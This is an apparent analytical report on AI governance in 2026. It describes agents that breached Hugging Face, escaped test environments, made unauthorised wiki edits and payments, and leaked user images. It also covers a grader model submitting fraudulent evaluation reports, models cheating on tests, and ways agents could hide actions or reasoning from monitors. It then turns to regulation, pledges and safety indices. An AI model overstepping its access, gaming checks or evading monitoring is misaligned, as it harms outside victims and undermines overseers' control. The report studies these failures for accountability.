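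The length of an interval also depends on where it is measured from. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

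Tracing the attack to its source took nine days, which is fairly quick, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the trouble to May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on May 12 and first reached the internet on May 26. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

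On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the messages, so they repaired the damage they could see, and testing resumed. Within a week, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Counting from May 26, OpenAI took 55 days to understand what was happening, about six times the figure in the table.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, but the company did not disclose this and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, for which companies have established procedures. But according to SiliconANGLE, it saw the wiki takeover as another example of misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not want or authorise),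 which it had already described in its research.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's statement that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI then wrote a disclosure framework, and Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covered the first reports under it on September 17.

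Some victims found out only by checking for themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own systems and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits. Readers never saw the edits, but the agents also sent millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

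Others may never learn that they were affected. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. To protect users' privacy during training, OpenAI had removed the information linking the images to their accounts, so it could not tell them.

### Whether the delays are getting shorter

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents on its disclosure page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest happened on October 6 and became public within ten days. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed another incident that was only a few weeks old, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

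Some of this large apparent improvement may be an illusion, because anyone who looks at the page in mid-October can see only the October incidents that OpenAI found almost at once. Suppose delays are always spread evenly between 0 and 120 days, with an average of 60. Ten days after a batch of incidents, only about 8% of them would be public, and their average delay would be five days.

A fair comparison would give every month's incidents the same time to surface. The May incidents were about five months old in mid-October, and the October incidents will reach that age in March 2027. If few more October cases have appeared by then, and OpenAI is still searching as hard, the delays really have become shorter.

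### What the developers changed

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run longer, until August 28. OpenAI was responding both to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking, so the pause does not show how the company would have reacted to the attack alone.

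OpenAI isolated its research environments more strictly and extended automatic monitoring to more of its agents' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Some work on Astra met the new standards, but much of the project stayed paused while engineers moved it to safer environments.

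A month later, on September 20, a research model gained limited internet access despite these changes. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. Training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

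In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026), OpenAI has said that it withheld a model that did not meet the company's safety requirements. In November, Inc. Russia (2026) described reports of a delay to GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

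Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, also suspended some evaluations. Meta blamed its incident on a mistake by Irregular, and OpenAI had a similar incident. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other companies in the same testing environment. These failures are therefore not independent, and repairing one environment may have prevented several more.

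Outsiders have checked only some of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and reported new weaknesses on October 22. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

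In November, OpenAI began a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the four, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The programme should reveal more than OpenAI's own reports do, but outsiders who cannot freely choose what to study may miss the same problems OpenAI has missed.

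### Two readings

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning a visible failure that shows a danger is real without causing a catastrophe. On a favourable reading, the warning worked, because developers found errors, published them and acted before anyone suffered grave harm. The attack was still the most severe case OpenAI had found by early October, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI lost weeks of training and a product release, while its competitors could carry on.

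OpenAI also published cases that outsiders might never have discovered. On June 26, one of its models made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found this in September while reviewing old records and disclosed it in October.

This reading does not explain why OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until Reuters published the story. It also fits poorly with the warnings that staff saw in May and with the escape in September, which came after a month of repairs. Five days after training resumed in October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

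On a less favourable reading, the year showed that developers could not control their systems and were slow to admit it. Victims or reporters often revealed the problems, similar failures recurred, and the developers decided for themselves how to respond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that significant loss of control was already happening. The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to object to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing of the failures.

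California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. His complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major developer had faced the same problem.

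But whoever published an incident first did not necessarily notice it first. OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki before Reuters reported it, and OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Even in the Hugging Face case, activity on OpenAI's internal systems set off the company's own alarm on July 19, so it would probably have found the attack within days if the victim had noticed nothing. If OpenAI responded only to exposure, as the less favourable reading holds, it is also hard to explain why it would shelve a model before release.

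The evidence suggests that OpenAI could find and repair many failures once it looked for them, but that it took a serious attack on another company, Hugging Face, to start the search. The review that followed uncovered the Medicare breach. Without the attack, the agents might have gone on entering other systems unnoticed for much longer.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had made a similar distinction after an earlier OpenAI pause. He praised the company for pausing to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail, but argued that better safeguards do not remove a model's tendency to break rules to finish a task. Fewer incidents after a fix could mean that the models behave better or that the safeguards are stronger, and only better behavior would still help if a safeguard failed.

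The absence of grave harm is also weaker evidence than it seems. The agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers at Hugging Face and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. They were looking for answers to a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. Some agents refused to take part, but the others continued without them. With that much access, a different goal alone might have led to much greater damage.

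The email incident disclosed in November stopped earlier. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing messages to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. For anyone to lose private information, the agent would have had to run the scripts and the company's defences would have had to let the messages out.

### What case reports leave out

Counts of AI incidents include only those that someone noticed. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and analysing about 50 petabytes of data. It had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That figure depends on what the agents did, but also on how much activity OpenAI recorded and how well it can search the records.

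The organisations that OpenAI alerted could help to estimate how many cases remain undetected. Suppose OpenAI asked 100 of them whether they had already noticed the agents, and 10 said yes. Suppose victims had also reported two cases that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI would then have found 100 cases and victims 12, with 10 found by both. The capture–recapture method used for incident databases would give an estimated total of 120 cases, including 18 that neither had found. The true number would probably be higher, because quiet intrusions are harder for both to detect.

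Published cases also reflect who is willing to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that its software found in public documents and that were described in enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. As with airlines that file many reports, the difference may show only that Anthropic is more open, not that its models misbehaved seven times as often.

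A successful repair also does not show that the same response would work on a more capable system. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. But its investigators had used hindsight to make the monitoring better at catching the kinds of behaviour found in this incident. The claim therefore partly reflects how well the monitoring catches behaviour it was improved to catch, and a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to detect.

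The monitoring also relies heavily on the reasoning models write as they work. In July, agents wrote openly that they might be breaking the rules. A more capable model might learn to leave out such statements, especially if training rewarded it for avoiding detection, and its records would look much like those of a model that followed the rules. Blumenthal claims in his letter that Astra is already harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models.

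Even if detection works, the response could be too slow. OpenAI's two 30-minute targets allow about an hour between the first concern and a pause. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so a pause within an hour would have stopped most of it, but a system that worked 60 times as fast could have finished the attack before the pause was due.

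## Governance quality: laws, pledges and ratings

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart training its models. Society would be safer if a government could also order a developer to stop, provided the government used this power well. Laws and regulators are part of a society's capacity to respond, and people can inspect them before anything goes wrong, but a law can exist for years without changing what anyone does.

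### From paper to effect

The table shows where the main AI rules of 2026 stood in early December on a four-step scale. A speed limit, for example, exists on paper once a council passes it and is in force once drivers must obey it. It is enforced when police stop people who drive too fast, and it has an effect if fewer people die than would have died without it.

| Rule | On paper | In force | Enforced | Effect on harm |
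|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Requests for information only | Unknown |
| EU ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | Yes | Since December 2, 2026 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet | None yet |
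| Illinois audits of AI developers | Yes | From 2028 | Not yet | None yet |
| White House accord | Yes, as a voluntary promise | No legal force | No agency has the power | Unknown |
| US order suspending one of Anthropic's models | Yes, under export-control rules | June 2026, since lifted | Yes | Unknown |

Among laws written for AI, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have gone furthest. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions before the end of that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, outside evaluations and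 monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

On September 11, after reports of OpenAI's escaped agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. By then, OpenAI had stopped and restarted training twice. On December 4, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January but had still only asked questions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

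Lawyers also disagree about what the law covers, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some say it covers only models already on the market, whereas many of the agents escaped during training or testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If those lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers begin only after training and testing, when the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened.

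Even a law that clearly applies may not deter anyone. Suppose a safety test would delay a release, and the developer expects a 10% chance of the maximum fine if it skips the test. The expected fine is 0.3% of annual turnover, or about one day's sales. A company that would lose more than that by waiting has a financial reason to skip the test. An order to withdraw the model could cost it much more, but that would deter the company only if it believed the Commission would issue one.

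A law's effect on harm will be easiest to measure when the harm is common. The EU's new ban covers "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission also used a separate law to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Suppose app stores in Europe and elsewhere each offered 100 of these apps before the ban, and a year later 20 remained in Europe and 60 elsewhere. The ban would seem to have removed 40 apps in Europe, because about 60 would probably have remained there without it. The true effect could be larger if the companies removed apps worldwide to comply with the ban. Nobody can make this comparison for engineered pandemics, because there are none to count.

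### American promises and orders

The United States has no comparable national law, yet its government acted sooner and more forcefully. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. A ranking based on laws written for AI would place the EU well above the United States, although only the American government had interrupted the release of a leading model.

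But outsiders cannot tell whether it interrupted the right ones. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, but officials did not publish its rules (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for them to be published so that Congress could use them in writing a law. Without the rules, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

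The White House accord is public but has no legal force. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test.

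That last omission could make the audits worthless as evidence. A company could hire a friendly auditor, ask it to check a few easy controls and truthfully announce that it had passed. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells AI audits and would gain from strict standards.

The accord may also be a first step. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of October 4. Until then, published audits that include failures would be better evidence than the signatures.

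### How slow is too slow

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 41 months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. METR estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours by spring 2026, an increase of at least 270-fold. METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours. Stanford HAI looked at a wider range of measures and similarly concluded that policies, safety tests and institutions for responsible AI are growing more slowly than the use of AI.

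The length of a regulatory delay depends on where the count begins. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4 came out. The Act became law in August 2024, about 17 months after GPT-4's release. Grace periods in the law account for another 24 months of delay, one year before the duties applied to new models and another before the Commission could enforce them.

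A delay can also produce better rules. Anyone writing detailed rules in March 2023 would have been thinking of chatbots, and might have written little about agents that break into other companies' computers. Thresholds based on training compute became outdated for the same reason. Companies may also change their behaviour before a deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

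The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties is harder to judge. The Commission delayed them by 12 to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Enforcing the duties on time might have caused confusion without making anyone safer. But people whose job applications are assessed by AI will wait longer for protection, and the EU was partly responsible for getting the standards ready on time.

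Delay is best compared with the adaptation buffer. A law that takes three years is early enough to help if a dangerous capability takes five years to spread, but two years late if the capability spreads in one.

### Thresholds and pledges

A company can withdraw its own pledge, which it cannot do with a law. Pledges are also easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a company will do. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would promise to stop at a certain danger level. An observer who was 50% confident that a developer was careful should become only 54% confident on hearing it make the promise. Now suppose the developer reaches that level, and stopping would be expensive. If 90% of the careful developers that promised to stop would do so, and 30% of the careless ones, then seeing the developer stop should raise the observer's confidence to 78%.

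OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such levels for its own models. At the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on September 1 it named Astra the first model to do so. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. OpenAI's case for releasing the model depends on these restrictions.

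The announcement is meaningful evidence because it went against OpenAI's commercial interests, drawing attention to the model's dangers and stopping the company from selling the model's full abilities widely. But the warning came seven weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and limiting what customers can do does not protect anyone from agents inside the company. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely, rather than afterwards. It also advised the company to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and to set thresholds that outsiders could measure and enforce.

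In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute replied that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. They called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems even when those systems were demonstrably unsafe.

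Anthropic's argument is plausible when a rival is close behind. But that is most likely during a race, which is also when a pause may be most needed. If every leading company will pause only if it has a lead, they may all continue even though each would prefer that they all stopped.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depend on several companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms others can verify. Nobody has defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. The offers may help negotiators, but they don't yet commit any company to anything.

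A company that drops a pledge to stop may still stop. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after removing its pledge. An observer would have had to track both the company's actions and its written policy to know that it had paused and that it had given itself more freedom to continue next time.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to combine policies and actions in a single grade. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3. Each expert graded every area and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

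| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
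| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the boundary. If all experts and areas counted equally, one expert grading one area a full letter higher would have added 1/42, or about 0.024, to the score, enough to keep the C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

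Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several panel members already had serious concerns about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but not necessarily a different ranking. Missing information is a bigger problem for the ranking. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but a company that does good work in private would also lose marks by not answering. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still be careful.

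Mistral told Axios that the index penalises models with open weights, whose safety controls each customer can design. It also argued that open models prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some merit for models that are not very dangerous, but criminals can also customise an open model, and nobody can recall it. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the most extensive AI law of the places where the rated companies are based. This suggests that a law on paper may relate only loosely to company practice.

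The grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, yet its agents reached the internet without permission a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and attacked Hugging Face the month after. Lower-ranked companies were not necessarily safer, because their agents may have been less capable or their incidents may have stayed secret.

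Tests of the models partly support the ranking. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for how often models cheat to get a good score. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. However, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, although the index ranks Google DeepMind far above xAI. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to manipulate with hidden instructions, so a single grade per company cannot show how much its models differ.

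### Scores for whole countries

Researchers have been grading governments for much longer than they have been grading AI companies. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 countries and territories, with data from 1996. They measure public accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, quality of regulation, rule of law and control of corruption. The Bank combines surveys of citizens and businesses with expert judgements. It treats each source as an imperfect measurement of the same hidden quality, and gives more weight to sources it estimates to be more accurate.

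Combining sources helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose nine sources each have a typical error of 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.6/√9, or 0.2. If the experts behind them read the same newspapers, so that the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 0.45, which is larger than it would be with just two independent sources.

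For most of the indicators' history, the Bank also rescaled each year's scores so that the world average was zero. The scores could therefore show that one country had fallen behind others, but not that governance had worsened worldwide. Someone asking how humanity is handling a transition needs to know about the worldwide change.

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracks democracy over time. It asks several experts about each country and uses a statistical model to adjust for how harshly each one grades. Its 2025 report found that democracy had fallen back to its 1985 level for the average person, but only to its 1996 level for the average country. The dates differ because democracy declined in some countries with very large populations, such as India.

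In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They used facts that require less judgement than expert ratings, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists governments imprison. Expert ratings may have fallen because the experts had become more pessimistic after reading so much about democracy's troubles.

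Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers linked to V-Dem replied that they had found little evidence of such a shift among their experts. They also argued that countable facts miss important changes. A government can take over television stations and frighten judges and still hold elections on schedule. The researchers have a good case against relying on election results alone, but shared pessimism is hard to rule out when the same people judge both the present and the past. The dispute is mainly about the global trend, so evidence of what particular governments did to courts and newspapers is more useful than the world average.

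Neither kind of score measures whether a government can understand or control AI. A country with honest courts and fair elections may still have nobody who can inspect an advanced model.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. For example, a school can get better exam results by persuading weak pupils not to take the exam instead of teaching its pupils more.

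The World Bank's Doing Business index shows how this can happen to a governance score. From 2003, the Bank published an annual report on how easily companies could do things like start up, get building permits and pay taxes, and it later ranked countries by the results. Governments began to aim for a higher rank. India made it a national goal and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could improve the rank of a country of over a billion people. Some reforms probably helped businesses, but the rank didn't measure how many businesses elsewhere had noticed a difference.

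The index also measured mainly what the law required. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared it with surveys in which managers reported how long permits and licences had taken. The legal times were a poor guide to companies' experience. Where enforcement was weak, that experience often depended on the deal a company could make with officials.

The people who produced the ranking also came under pressure. In 2020, the Bank found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China had ranked 78th in the 2018 edition and should have ranked 85th. A law firm hired by the Bank reported in 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders named, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the index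 that September.

A simple model shows how a score can become a worse measure of quality once it is a target. Suppose the score is the sum of real quality and cosmetic effort, which vary independently. If quality has a variance of 1 and cosmetic effort a variance of 0.25, the correlation between the score and quality is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Once the score becomes a target, some governments or companies put much more effort into appearances than others. If the variance of cosmetic effort rises to 3, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though real quality has not changed.

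AI ratings face the same danger. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, criticised Stanford's transparency index for giving too much weight to things companies can fix on paper. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies, and lists ways they can raise their grades "with relatively modest effort". Some of its indicators are hard to satisfy with documents alone. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking against it.

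It is harder to pass tests of how models behave by writing a policy, but a developer can train a model on published tests until it passes them without becoming safer in other situations. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. If a developer's scores then rise on the public tests but not on the secret ones, it has probably been training its models to pass the public tests.

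## Preparedness scores and exercises, tested by COVID-19

The same AI model could do far more damage in one country than in another. If criminals use it to attack hospital computers, the harm depends partly on how quickly hospitals install security updates and whether their staff can work on paper for a week. Testing the model or grading the company that built it can't measure this preparedness, so some researchers score a society's resources in advance, and governments stage mock crises to see what people do. The COVID-19 pandemic tested both methods.

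### Scoring a country's resilience to AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. An assessor first chooses a risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and works out how it could lead to harm. The assessor then examines the country's vulnerability, meaning the background conditions that expose it to harm; its coping capacity, meaning the resources for responding in the immediate aftermath; and its adaptive capacity, meaning the policies that reduce the risk over years. Nobody can measure these directly, so the assessor uses several indicators for each, drawn from statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion.

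| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online, share of businesses that have had an incident | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, how widely users install security updates | Stockpiles of medicines, emergency workers with special training |
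| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future specialists, security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

The categories overlap. Hospital beds count towards vulnerability, but hospitals also need them to cope with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded, which would have separated it from the ability to cope, but decided this harm would be too hard to measure. They also left out loss of control over AI, because they thought nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness for it.

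An assessment of Australia applied the framework using public data, and some of the results seem to conflict. A United Nations agency put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of dangerous research, but it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Other indicators were rough substitutes for what they were meant to measure. The assessment used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the number of security professionals, though many of them may know little about security. It also gave the national plan for chemical and biological incidents a B-, a grade it attributes to Claude, apparently Anthropic's AI model.

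The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined how much resilience is enough or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only which countries are ahead, and a country can rank high and still be unprepared. Their strongest conclusion was a list of things Australia might improve, such as its medical stockpiles and the security of government computers.

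A better baseline would come from the threat. Suppose attackers with AI can turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack in three days. A country whose hospitals take ten days to install the fix is not resilient enough, even if hospitals everywhere else take twenty. The baseline would also have to change as AI improved. If attackers needed only one day, a country that had cut its own time from ten days to four would still have fallen further behind in relative terms, taking four times as long as the attackers instead of just over three.

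### Scoring a company's effect on resilience

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to assess whether companies that supply AI agents make society more or less resilient. Four of its 16 indicators cover vulnerability, including how widely customers use a company's agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Another four cover coping capacity, such as whether someone can halt an agent and whether the company repairs the harm it causes. The other eight cover adaptive capacity, including public incident reports, safety tests by outsiders and tools that strengthen other organisations' defences.

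Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 passages. The documents were most detailed on measures that also fit Microsoft's product strategy, such as security tools and a verifiable identity for each agent. They were weaker on commitments that could conflict with its commercial interests, such as emergency shutdowns and compensation for people harmed. Microsoft's highest risk level includes systems that could fully automate AI research. The documents require only further review and safeguards for these systems and do not rule out releasing them.

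The method measures what a company writes, which may differ from what it does and is easy to misread. Simons and colleagues found 15 matches for the indicator on correcting errors, but "remediation" in the documents generally meant fixing security problems, not compensating people. They also concluded that the documents did not cover rapid intervention, although their table lists a Microsoft product that can detect and stop an agent's risky actions. Another reader might have coded those passages differently, and Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent readers would agree.

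They also suggest checking whether companies that do better on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether the indicators measure resilience. Researchers have already tried a similar check on scores for pandemic preparedness.

### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, produced it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index's six categories range from laboratories and hospitals to political stability. The average country scored about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

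Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 mostly rich countries' scores on the index with their performance against COVID-19 up to May 15, 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. Countries with higher scores tended to perform worse. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, performed best of the 36 countries, while the United States ranked 32nd for performance and the United Kingdom 35th.

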